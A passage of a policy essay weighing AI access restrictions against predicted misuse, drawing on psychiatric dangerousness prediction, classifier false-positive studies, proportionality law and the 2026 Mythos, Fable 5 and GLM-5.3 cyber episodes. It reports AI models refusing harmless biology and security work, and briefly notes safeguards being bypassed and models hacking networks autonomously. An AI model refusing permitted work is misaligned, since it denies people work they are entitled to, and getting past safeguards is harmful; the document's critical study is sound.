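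At this point anyone who wants to restrict access can use the rule to justify it. Nobody has data that could distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance, so the answer depends on how bad an outcome the decision-maker can imagine. The same reasoning would keep people out of microbiology courses. If a course is worth $100,000 to a student, a university would have to reject any applicant with more than a one-in-100-million chance of using it to start that pandemic.

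A developer shouldn't ignore a possible catastrophe because its probability is hard to measure. It should also count large but improbable benefits, since one of the biologists refused access might have found a treatment for a common disease.

The rule works better as one condition among several. Floud and Young's presumption of harmlessness could be another. It requires some evidence about a person before anyone treats her as dangerous, however large H is. Restrictions on a whole capability need different evidence, such as a demonstration that the model can help with the attack. How far precaution can make up for missing evidence is a question of proportionality.

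### What happened to the Baxstrom patients

Courts and hospitals predicted dangerousness long before AI companies did, and the best-known test of their predictions came about by accident. New York kept Johnnie Baxstrom in a prison hospital after his sentence for assault ended in 1961, because psychiatrists thought him too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the US Supreme Court ruled that the state had denied him equal protection of the law by not giving him the jury review available to other people facing commitment. New York then moved 967 patients from its two hospitals for the "criminally insane" to 18 civil hospitals, where the staff were afraid of them.

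In *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience*, Steadman reported what happened over the next four years. His team examined the hospital and criminal records of 246 of the patients, a random sample of 199 men and all 47 women. About 20% had any record of assault, in hospital or outside. The 121 who returned to the community spent an average of 28.5 months at liberty, during which police arrested 21 of them and courts convicted nine. Only 26 of the full 967 went back to a hospital for the criminally insane.

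The psychiatrists had in effect predicted that all 967 patients were too dangerous for a civil hospital. Even if we count every patient with a recorded assault as a correct prediction, they were wrong about four in five.

The patients were not typical, however. They were 47 years old on average and had spent about 14 years in these hospitals, so many may once have been more dangerous than they were in 1966. Most also spent time in a civil hospital before going home, and some never went home. The psychiatrists' opinions may have had some value. Among 359 patients they had approved for transfer in the two years before the ruling, only 6% had a recorded assault, although this group was at least ten years older.

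Steadman hoped to identify which patients would be violent, but was disappointed. He scored their criminal histories from 0 to 15. The patients who went back averaged 9.2, compared with 6.0 for all the men, but more than 90% of those who scored 9 or above never went back.

Combining the criminal history score with age predicted violence better. Among 98 patients released into the community, 36 were under 50 and scored at least 5. Eleven of those 36 became violent, compared with three of the other 62. But detaining the higher-risk group would have meant holding 25 people who did not become violent to stop 11 who did. Predicting that none of the 98 would become violent would have produced 14 mistakes, compared with 28 using age and criminal history.

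Under the expected-loss rule, detention is harder to justify than the AI restriction, even though the prediction of violence was some 300 times more reliable, because the person detained has much more to lose. With 25 harmless people for every 11 violent ones, detention is justified only if the violence it prevents is at least about 2.3 times as bad as the detention. Few assaults are that much worse than years in a locked hospital for a harmless person.

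Psychiatrists have since moved towards structured tools, which cover the same factors for every patient. One is the HCR-20, a list of 20 items on a person's history, present mental state and future circumstances. *Differences Between Readmitted and Non-readmitted Women in an Italian Forensic Unit* describes how Green and colleagues applied it to 142 people whom New York had moved out of a forensic hospital after insanity verdicts. Of its three scales, only the historical one was associated with who later had to return. An AI company usually has no such history for a new user, so it can't use one to distinguish an honest user from someone planning a first attack.

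These tools have made predictions more consistent and easier to check. Slobogin cites a study in which parole boards that used statistical tools showed no racial bias in release decisions. But the worst crimes are rare, so even a fairly accurate tool can wrongly flag many more people than it catches. *Does compulsory community treatment for discharged forensic hospital patients work?* reports on a follow-up of 843 patients discharged from a secure unit in England. Within five years, 43.8% had a new conviction, but only 3.1%, or about 26 people, had one for an offence serious enough for a life sentence. A tool that caught 80% of those 26 and wrongly flagged 20% of the rest would flag about 21 of them and 163 others.

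### How often AI safeguards block harmless requests

Researchers can measure an AI model's false-positive rate by sending it questions they know to be harmless and counting how many it refuses. They can't calculate the probability that a blocked user meant harm (the positive predictive value) without also knowing what share of real users are dangerous, so no published figure gives this probability.

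At launch, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of Fable 5's sessions involved a fallback. That figure counts both correct and mistaken blocks, and it is an average that includes many people who never mention biology or security. The classifier added after the June export order flags more harmless coding requests, but Anthropic did not say how many more.

Outside testers found much higher false-positive rates in the subjects the classifiers cover. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a small test using 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics but all 15 in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. It blocked only 11 of the 15 in virology, a much riskier subject. The older Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

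*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, collected results from larger evaluations. Fable 5 fell back to the older model on about 8% of a general set of tasks and 35% of a set of long, complex ones. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93% to 56%. The small exam test had found no blocks in computer security, perhaps because it asked about concepts instead of giving the model tasks to carry out.

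Anthropic had blocked almost all biology on purpose. It said the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it built a more precise filter. In August it rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mostly on everyday health questions and educational ones. If Anthropic can now safely answer most of the requests it was blocking in June, most of those blocks were not stopping misuse. People with biology questions faced them for about two months because Anthropic released the model before the better filter was ready.

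Professional biologists gained much less. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable" for professional research. LatchBio, a biology software company, tested the newer Fable 5.1 on its release day in September. The model answered seven of the 100 drug-development tasks in one set. It often refused to analyse how human genetic variants affect drug response, but it never refused a task about zebrafish or mice. On another set, it refused 49.3% of the time when LatchBio ran it through one piece of software and 16.8% through another, so the refusal rate varied for reasons unrelated to users' intentions.

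Yet as of September 2026, Anthropic's support pages list biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. Both accounts could be right, because they may measure different things. Anthropic wants the filter to block dual-use research, so the filter works as intended when it blocks an honest pharmacologist, even though it is wrong as a prediction that she would misuse the answer.

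Comparisons between developers suggest that some over-blocking is avoidable. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same protein-design tasks with three kinds of target: ordinary human proteins, proteins from dangerous pathogens, and toxins or proteins from the most tightly controlled organisms. Refusal rates for the human proteins ranged from 0% to 91.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of these tasks, up from 33.3% for Opus 4.6. Both versions refused every task in the most dangerous group, so the newer model's additional refusals brought no safety benefit on this test. But the test used undisguised requests, and a wider filter may still help against people who disguise theirs.

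Opus 4.7 did much better in the test by Marshall and colleagues, where it answered 78.7% of 144 harmless biology questions. Many of those questions asked for general knowledge, while RefusalBench asked for practical design work, so a false-positive rate means little unless we know what questions were asked. Most of the 52 models answered over 98% of the harmless questions, and the models that refused dangerous requests most often also tended to refuse harmless ones most often. But this trade-off can change. Between May and July, the share of risky requests that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless ones it answered barely changed. It had started with a much lower refusal rate than the Claude models, which presumably made improvement easier.

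### Why mistaken refusals stay hidden

A developer can't tell when it has refused a harmless user, because she never gets the chance to show what she would have done with access. If no attack follows, the refusal looks like a success whether or not the user was dangerous. The developer is more likely to find out that it gave access to a dangerous user, because an attack leaves victims and evidence.

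The people who run safeguards therefore hear about missed attacks much more often than about mistaken refusals, which gives them a reason to keep tightening restrictions. Steadman saw a similar tendency in New York, where psychiatrists kept many harmless patients in secure hospitals to avoid releasing a few dangerous ones. He noted that the public wanted this caution. People learned how often the psychiatrists were wrong only because of the court order.

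Complaints and figures on overturned bans reveal only mistakes that users notice and think worth reporting. Fable 5's original filter on AI development work was hidden, so users could not notice its mistakes.

Developers can also look for mistakes by sending their classifiers harmless test questions, although this finds only the errors someone thought to test for. They can have people review blocked requests, as Anthropic does with the traffic it saves for 30 days, but a reviewer who sees only the text faces the same ambiguity as the classifier.

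A developer could come closest to replicating the Baxstrom order by letting through a small random share of flagged requests and watching what people do with the answers. It could reasonably do this with requests in Anthropic's safety margin, which the company already believes are probably harmless. Doing it with requests for help making a pathogen more infectious would be irresponsible, so the predictions that matter most are the hardest to check.

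The August update offers a partial test, because Anthropic now allows many questions that it blocked in June. If it finds no misuse among them, that would be good evidence that the earlier blocks prevented very little. Others could learn from the result only if Anthropic published it.

### Who bears the mistakes

In the worked example, each harmless user has a 1% chance of being flagged. In practice, mistakes are much less evenly spread. If all 99,999 false flags fell on a group of 200,000 people who work in security or biology, about half of that group would be flagged and no other harmless user would notice the screening.

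The freelance security tester is in the unlucky group because her ordinary work looks like an attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from student teams defending computer networks in an American competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, if evasive or uselessly vague answers count as refusals. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker can use them. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others.

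The models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers rewrote the first group without the mention of authorisation, the rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the gap wasn't simply due to riskier requests. A model has good reason to give a claim of authorisation little weight, since a criminal can make it too, but treating it as a sign of guilt penalises honest people for explaining themselves. Newer models may handle this better, but they still can't verify a claim in a prompt, which is an argument for programmes like OpenAI's Daybreak that check who someone is by other means.

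When a model wrongly refuses the tester, other people can lose too. If nobody else finds the flaw she was looking for, the software company's customers keep using a vulnerable product. A developer that counts only her subscription as the benefit lost will therefore set B too low and refuse too many people.

Anthropic also charges for certain requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before the model has written anything, which it says helps disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It does not charge for requests blocked at that stage in other categories, so the tester would usually avoid the charge but a biologist wouldn't. Charging makes it more expensive to probe the filter for gaps, but it also lets the company earn money from requests it blocks by mistake.

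### Nationality and affiliation as proxies

A provider can't see what a user intends, so it may rely on something easier to check, such as nationality or employer. Even if such a trait is correlated with misuse, nearly everyone who has it may intend no misuse.

Suppose that 2 million of the 10 million users are nationals of one country, and that they include 60 of the 100 dangerous users. A national of that country is then six times as likely to be dangerous as anyone else, but 1,999,940 of the 2 million are harmless. If the provider excluded them all, it would turn away about 33,000 harmless people for each dangerous one, compared with about 1,010 if it used the screen, and it would miss the other 40 dangerous users.

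The provider could combine the flag with the user's country. Flagged users from that country would include about 337 harmless people for each dangerous one, compared with about 2,020 among flagged users from elsewhere. If the harm from an attacker were 1,000 times the benefit to an honest user, the provider would refuse the first group and serve the second under the expected-loss rule, even when they sent identical requests. This would minimise the total loss, but more of it would fall on harmless people because of their nationality.

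Anyone who thinks that is unfair needs a principle other than minimising loss. Every statistical prediction relies on groups. The risk tools that Slobogin defends, for example, estimate the danger posed by groups of offenders. But an offender with a long record is in a high-risk group partly because of what he has done, which isn't true of someone grouped by country of birth. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active chemical or biological weapons programmes. That is a reason to worry about those governments, but it is very little evidence about a freelancer who holds one of their passports.

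Nationality also becomes less informative once attackers know a provider is using it. A state-backed group can recruit someone with an acceptable passport or set up a company abroad, while honest users keep giving their real details. If 40 of the 60 dangerous nationals evaded the rule, it would stop 20 attackers and exclude about 2 million people. That is one attacker for every 100,000 people excluded, the same rate as excluding people at random.

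Affiliation is usually a better proxy. An employer can supervise its staff, secure its computers and answer for what they do, so a provider has some reason to prefer applicants who have one. The tester has no employer to offer those assurances, but that is weak evidence that she is dangerous. A provider could ask her for other assurances, such as a record of flaws she has responsibly reported or confirmation from the companies that paid her for them.

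## When is a restriction proportionate to harm that has not happened?

Weighing expected losses can justify almost any restriction if somebody imagines a large enough disaster. The precautionary principle, which governments use to decide when to act on incomplete evidence, has a similar weakness in its strong form. The proportionality test, which courts use to decide whether a restriction is too burdensome, is more demanding because courts must also consider what the restricted people lose. Both require facts about the danger, and since April 2026 many of these have come from AI models that can hack.

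### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. Under its weak form, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to act against a serious threat. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed on a version limited to serious or irreversible damage and to cost-effective measures. Few people would disagree with the weak form. It allows a developer to restrict a model before anyone has used it in an attack, but it doesn't specify which models to restrict.

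The strong form of the precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof. If an activity might cause serious harm, its supporters must show that it is safe before anyone may go ahead with it. Anthropic followed this pattern in 2025 when it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not show that the model was far enough below its danger threshold.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because it forbids every option. A regulator that keeps a new medicine off the market until it has proof of safety will prevent some side effects, but some patients will die waiting. If the regulator must avoid anything that might cause serious harm, it can neither approve the medicine nor delay it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems helpful only because people notice some risks,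 often the new and vivid ones, and overlook the rest.

The strong principle also forbids both choices Anthropic had with Claude Mythos. Releasing the model to everyone might have helped criminals break into a great deal of software. Withholding it left most defenders without the model, and criminals could still find the same flaws by other means.

Defenders of precaution reply by limiting it to the worst cases. Sunstein himself accepts that regulators may guard against the worst case when nobody can put a probability on a catastrophic outcome, as long as they consider the cost. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) sets stricter conditions, borrowing from John Rawls: nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, people care fairly little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the alternatives could lead to an outcome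 hardly anyone could accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, which rules out merely imagined disasters.

Help with making a virus more contagious comes close to meeting these conditions. Hardly anyone could accept a pandemic, and most users lose nothing if a model won't discuss the subject. The condition about gains is in doubt, because a few biologists might have used the answers to develop a treatment. Help with hacking fits the conditions less well, because security teams gain a lot from a model that finds flaws and victims recover from most attacks, although an attack on a hospital or a power grid could kill people.

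Another reason for caution is that a developer can widen gated access later but can't take back a model it has published. Toh and Jain add that tests of the original model are weak evidence about the altered versions other people make from it. These are good reasons to start cautiously, but not to keep a restriction once better evidence arrives. Delaying access can also do permanent damage, for example if criminals attack a hospital through a flaw that the withheld model would have found.

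### Harm prevented and benefits lost

Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to compare the two sides. They describe a "Misuse Chain", in which someone acquires a capability and misuses it, the misuse causes harm, and other people respond. Restricting access intervenes at the start of the chain, where the Misuse-Use Tradeoff tends to be worst, so they recommend estimating two ratios first:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

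Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses affected ÷ share of uses affected) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those uses)

If the product of the two ratios is greater than 1, the harm the restriction prevents is greater than the benefit it destroys. This is the expected-loss rule applied to all users at once.

One of their examples uses an OpenAI tool for detecting AI-written text, which caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Suppose an email service deleted every message the tool flagged, and that all the AI-written messages were scams and all the human ones were honest. The Targetedness Ratio would be 26 ÷ 9, or about 2.9. Deleting the messages would be worthwhile only if the scams did at least 35% as much harm as the honest messages did good.

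The ratios show whether a restriction is better than nothing, but not which restriction is best. A filter that stops 1% of misuses and 0.01% of honest uses has a Targetedness Ratio of 100. A filter that stops 99% of misuses and 1% of honest uses has a ratio of only 99, though it prevents 99 times as much harm. To choose between them, a developer has to subtract the total benefit lost from the total harm prevented, which requires guessing the number of misuses because there may not have been any yet.

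Anderljung and Hazell argue that the case for restricting a capability is stronger when later measures don't work well or when the harm is large. States try to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, for example, because the weapons are hard to defend against and retaliation risks escalation. Harm may be large compared with the benefits, as with DeepNude, an app that removed people's clothing in photographs. It may also be large in absolute terms, as with designing new toxins, even if the same software does more good by helping to discover medicines. In that case, they think developers should be willing to spend more on a precise restriction rather than settle for a crude filter.

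Finally, a restriction can also be proportionate when it hardly affects honest users. For example, a developer can mark a model's output so that investigators can trace it. This makes abusers easier to catch and still lets everyone use the model.

Sometimes the best place for a restriction is a later step in the misuse rather than the AI itself. Someone who designs a toxin on a computer still has to make it, so companies that synthesise chemicals could screen their orders. The 2025 version of the paper, which Anderljung and Hazell wrote with Moritz von Knebel, gives the similar example of screening orders for synthetic DNA. Biologists could then use a model more freely and face a check only when they ordered dangerous material. Someone able to make the DNA without a supplier would escape the check, so screening orders can't replace every restriction on the model.

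### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a capability adds beyond what people could do without it. Attackers had search engines, hacking software and older AI models before the newest model came out. If an attack would succeed 30% of the time with those tools and 33% with the new model, the new model's marginal risk is three percentage points. Someone who tests only the new model will see the 33% and may attribute all of it to the model.

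In 2024 the NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, used similar reasoning about open-weight models. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them, as Toh and Jain note. It recommended that the government prepare to monitor the risks and act if they grew.

Whether a restriction is proportionate depends on the baseline used to measure what a model adds to attackers' abilities. If every developer compares its model with a rival's latest, each release will seem to add almost nothing, even if the releases together add a great deal over a year. A developer should therefore also compare its model with what attackers had before the recent round of releases. It should also assess each task separately, because a model can help a lot with one part of an attack and little with another.

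### What Mythos added

In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* The review distinguishes between finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit for it, both of which an attacker needs to do.

Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen standard tests into one index and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because certain tests used an early version of Mythos Preview and others were so easy that both models scored close to the maximum. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found the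 model more capable than its predecessors.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% higher in April than its 2025 level, and 262% higher in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so they may have found more flaws mainly because they were searching more. Earlier models were also already good at this work. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier AI tools.

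Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding software flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That can save people a lot of time. Epoch AI also concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, and that general access would probably have forced companies to fix software much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

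These findings support restricting exploit writing more than restricting the search for flaws. Mythos Preview added most to exploit writing, which a criminal needs, while a company can often repair a flaw without exploiting it. Fable 5's classifiers restricted both tasks. But the two are hard to separate completely. Mythos Preview raised few false alarms partly because it could check a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it, as the freelance security tester often does.

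Withholding the model may also have hurt defenders less than it seems, because many of them couldn't keep up with the flaws they already knew about. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview in a single release of its Firefox browser. But of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to 281 open-source projects by late May, only 97, or about 6%, had patches. Krikorian thinks this is a reason to give software maintainers more access, since the model could help them with repairs. For projects without enough staff, however, more searching would mostly have made the backlog longer.

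The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test of OpenAI's newest models on a simulated company network, which had stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The institute ran the models without their cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A member of the public couldn't expect the same result, but the test shows how much hacking ability the safeguards hold back.

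### The attacks of autumn 2026

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete exploits on its own. Barry identifies it as the best open-weight model for hacking and estimates that it is 6-7 months behind the best closed models (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) treat GLM-5.3's arrival as support for Anthropic's decision to limit the release of Mythos. They argue that the limited release gave defenders a head start, during which Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in showing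 both that the limited release helped defenders and that its safeguards work better than GLM-5.3's.

For some time, cyberattacks didn't increase as people had feared. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported much the same on 3 November, although the maintainers of the Linux kernel had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month.

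Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were running software designed for security testing with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC may have been counting something different from the officials quoted earlier in November. If some attackers are only replacing their old tools with AI, AI-assisted attacks can rise sharply while the total rises much less.

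The rise came after a capable open-weight model was available, which is consistent with Anthropic's claim that gating gained time, but this is weak evidence. Attackers need time to adopt any new tool, and the hacking software was also spreading. Their reliance on open models and resellers might mean that gating had kept them from the best models, or only that they preferred something cheap.

Other parts of the NCSC's account count against gating. Attackers who used open models were exploiting familiar weaknesses and didn't need anything that OpenAI or Anthropic was withholding. The agency said the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked, but made attacks faster and cheaper, so that an attacker could find a forgotten password or key in minutes. It also said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. By Anderljung and Hazell's reasoning, that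 weakens the case for restricting capabilities, at least against ordinary attacks.

Some people conclude that withholding Mythos was never necessary. The researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected that attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change. He cited how little had happened in the month after GLM-5.3's release. After a wave of serious security flaws that some people called "Black October", Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it and unsure that "fine" was the right word.

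GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of his claim because it appeared about four months after Anthropic's partners started finding and repairing flaws. Attackers who used it therefore faced better-defended software than they would have in April. If its release did less damage than people feared, that head start may be part of the reason.

A head start also protects people only once they have installed the fixes. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model identified the flaws and built an attack that could read the files of anyone who loaded a malicious web page. Attackers can therefore learn from every published fix before users receive it, and a programme like Glasswing produces a great many.

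Specialists disagree about whether attackers or defenders would benefit more if everyone had the same tools. Krikorian argues that openness has consistently favoured defenders, who are more numerous and better coordinated. Martin reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks attackers can currently use AI more freely than defenders can. If Chismon is right, releasing a model to both sides at once helps attackers first, which supports a short period of restricted access. But even a short delay would harm defenders if Krikorian is right.

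### Less restrictive ways to control access

A restriction is hard to defend if something milder would work about as well. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes matching the answers a user can get to their verified credentials. Classifiers would sort the model's answers into categories such as advanced virology, and the system would check that the user had the credentials for that category before showing an answer. Everyday questions would need no check. If the classifier was confident that an answer required a credential, the system would refuse an unverified user and explain which credential was needed. In borderline cases the model would answer, and the provider would keep a record for later review.

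Requiring a credential for each advanced answer would also help against someone who splits a forbidden request into innocent-looking technical questions. In a more speculative version, developers would build the check into the model. They would train a small part of the model only on virology, along with a gate that switches that part on when needed. Whenever the gate did so, it would trigger the credential check. Nobody has yet shown that this works in large models.

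Wybitul's proposal doesn't solve the tester's problem. Its first version would require an organisation's email address and confirmation from the organisation for any cybersecurity material beyond the most basic textbooks, and she has no organisation to provide either. Wybitul acknowledges that the system would produce unequal access, false positives and privacy problems. A provider could reduce the inequality by also accepting her record of reported flaws as a credential.

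Toh and Jain use "proportionate" differently from the courts. Under their multi-tier model, access would narrow as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase. An independent body would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record, then assign it to the highest tier indicated by any of the four ratings. A developer that hadn't yet demonstrated its system's safety would get the narrowest access within a tier or a provisional place in the next one up. This rule resembles the strong precautionary principle. Toh and Jain warn against locking down low-risk systems out of fear of powerful ones, but their scoring doesn't measure what excluded users lose, which a court would have to consider.

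Monitoring can sometimes replace refusal. Anderljung and Hazell suggest looking at a user's behaviour across many requests, which reveals more than any single request. Monitoring suits hacking fairly well, because even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on the simulated network took more than five hours, so a provider watching the account could notice and stop it. It is much less useful when a single answer could do the damage, as with a missing step in making a pathogen. It also reduces the privacy of everyone the provider watches, including people it would never have refused.

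A developer can also limit what a model will attack. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model trained to stay within the scope a researcher sets. This should reduce accidents, but OpenAI still has to know whether the researcher has permission to test the target.

Finally, restrictions can expire. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* argues that banning a model can at best delay the problem briefly, but that the delay might help if people used it. A developer that restricts a model to give others time should therefore say what it expects them to do with it, and end the restriction when they have done it or when attackers have equally good tools.

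### The four-step proportionality test

German courts developed the proportionality test, and courts in Canada, Britain and many other places now use versions of it. They ask:

1. Does the restriction have a legitimate aim?
2. Does it help to achieve that aim?
3. Would a less restrictive measure achieve the aim about as well?
4. Are the benefits large enough to justify what people lose?

A British case shows how the proportionality test applies to predicted misuse. In 2009 the Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because it feared that people working on Iran's nuclear programme might use the bank's services. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled the order unlawful despite its important aim, partly because the Treasury had not justified singling out one bank when comparable banks posed the same risk.

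The test binds public authorities, but companies can use it as a looser guide.

### Know-your-customer rules

Preventing serious attacks is a legitimate aim for identity checks, as long as companies don't use the data for something else, such as advertising. The checks help achieve this aim by deterring misuse and slowing down banned users who try to return. But they can't prevent misuse of GLM-5.3, which people can run without an account. A reseller can also pass an identity check and then let strangers send requests through its account. Providers can respond by limiting how much one account can do and looking for signs that many people are sharing it. Identity checks pass the second step, which only requires a measure to contribute to its aim, but their contribution is modest.

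Whether identity checks pass the third step depends on what the customer wants to do. For everyday use, classifiers and account monitoring already catch much of what an identity check would, so a rule requiring everyone to show a passport fails. For writing exploits or advanced work on pathogens, a check passes if it collects as little as possible, because anonymity would let a banned attacker open a new account the same day. For example, an outside company could confirm that an applicant is a real person who isn't banned, and then delete the documents.

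The fourth step depends mostly on privacy. An identity check can attach a legal name to questions about an illness, a divorce or a political protest. Stolen records could expose people to fraud or blackmail, and people without an accepted document lose access. In the earlier example, checking everyone would mean collecting 10 million people's documents to look for 100 dangerous users. These harms are too great to justify identity checks for ordinary use, but the benefits probably outweigh them when only a small group of users seeking a dangerous capability is checked.

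### Tiered access

Access tiers have a legitimate aim if they are based on the level of danger, but their legitimacy is less clear if they mainly keep out a developer's competitors.

The evidence that tiers work is somewhat better than the evidence that identity checks alone do. According to Epoch AI, the biggest recent jump was in writing exploits, and a tier can restrict that ability while leaving the rest of the model available. Tests by Fasano and colleagues suggest that well-built safeguards can stop simple attempts to bypass them. Tiers therefore pass the second step for capabilities that open models don't yet have. A tier that blocks something GLM-5.3 does as well will stop few attackers, because they can download GLM-5.3.

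Tiered access passes the third step more easily than withholding because it is milder, but some of its conditions may fail. OpenAI's exceptions to its business-only rule for Red suggest that it can vet individuals. A government that imposed such a rule would have to explain why an identity check, a hardware key, a record of responsible work and close logging would not be enough for a freelancer. OpenAI can answer that vetting individuals costs too much, though this becomes less convincing as freelancers lose more work.

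At the fourth step, most users lose little, because the lower tiers do nearly everything they want. The burden falls on people like the tester and on users of the software she would have examined. The balance favours tiered access when people like her have a realistic way to qualify. The case is much weaker when they don't, because the developer is then placing most of the burden on a group that includes some of the people best able to reduce the danger.

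### Withholding a capability

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls Project Glasswing a "differential access program". The project aims to let defenders repair software before criminals have the same tools, which is a legitimate aim.

Withholding Mythos also helped to achieve its aim. Anthropic's partners had about four months before GLM-5.3 appeared, and they found thousands of flaws in that time. Slow repairs reduced the benefit but did not eliminate it, so the decision passes the second step.

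The third step is harder to judge. If Anthropic was right in early June that nobody had yet built strong enough safeguards, releasing the model in April with filters and monitoring would not have protected people as well as restricting access did. Anthropic could perhaps have admitted more partners sooner. A milder option existed from 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards, and withholding the whole model after that date would have failed this step. Anthropic withheld only the version without cybersecurity safeguards, which is closer to tiered access.

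In spring 2026 the benefits of the restriction also seem to have outweighed the losses. It denied attackers a large improvement in writing exploits, and defenders outside Glasswing could still use earlier models that were already good at finding flaws. By autumn the balance had changed, because criminals could download GLM-5.3, an open model that does much the same thing as the restricted one. In that situation, withholding a model mainly disadvantages people who follow the rules, and the objection in the Bank Mellat case applies. GLM-5.3 may still be weaker than Anthropic's current Mythos model, so there could be a case for withholding whatever capabilities GLM-5.3 lacks.

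The Zero Energy results show a higher level of ability, so an answer about Mythos in April can't settle whether a restriction is proportionate now. If open models stay six to seven months behind, a reasonable default would be for any decision to withhold a hacking capability to lapse after six months. A developer that wanted longer would have to show that open models still couldn't match the capability and that defenders were still using the time. The same deadline would make less sense for help with pathogens, because vaccines usually take longer than software patches and a restriction might have to last for years. The developer should then have to keep showing, with new tests, that its model adds something dangerous to what people can already find elsewhere.

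## What happened when the US government cut off two models in June 2026?

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 is the clearest case so far of a government restricting AI because of predicted misuse. It barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. The US government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and no official had publicly identified any harm from Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

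### From release to shutdown

Officials had been uneasy about Anthropic's hacking models for weeks. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws partly on reporting by The Washington Post, the administration approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. The company that some news reports named denied any such link. Before Fable 5 came out, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, was already pushing for emergency export controls.

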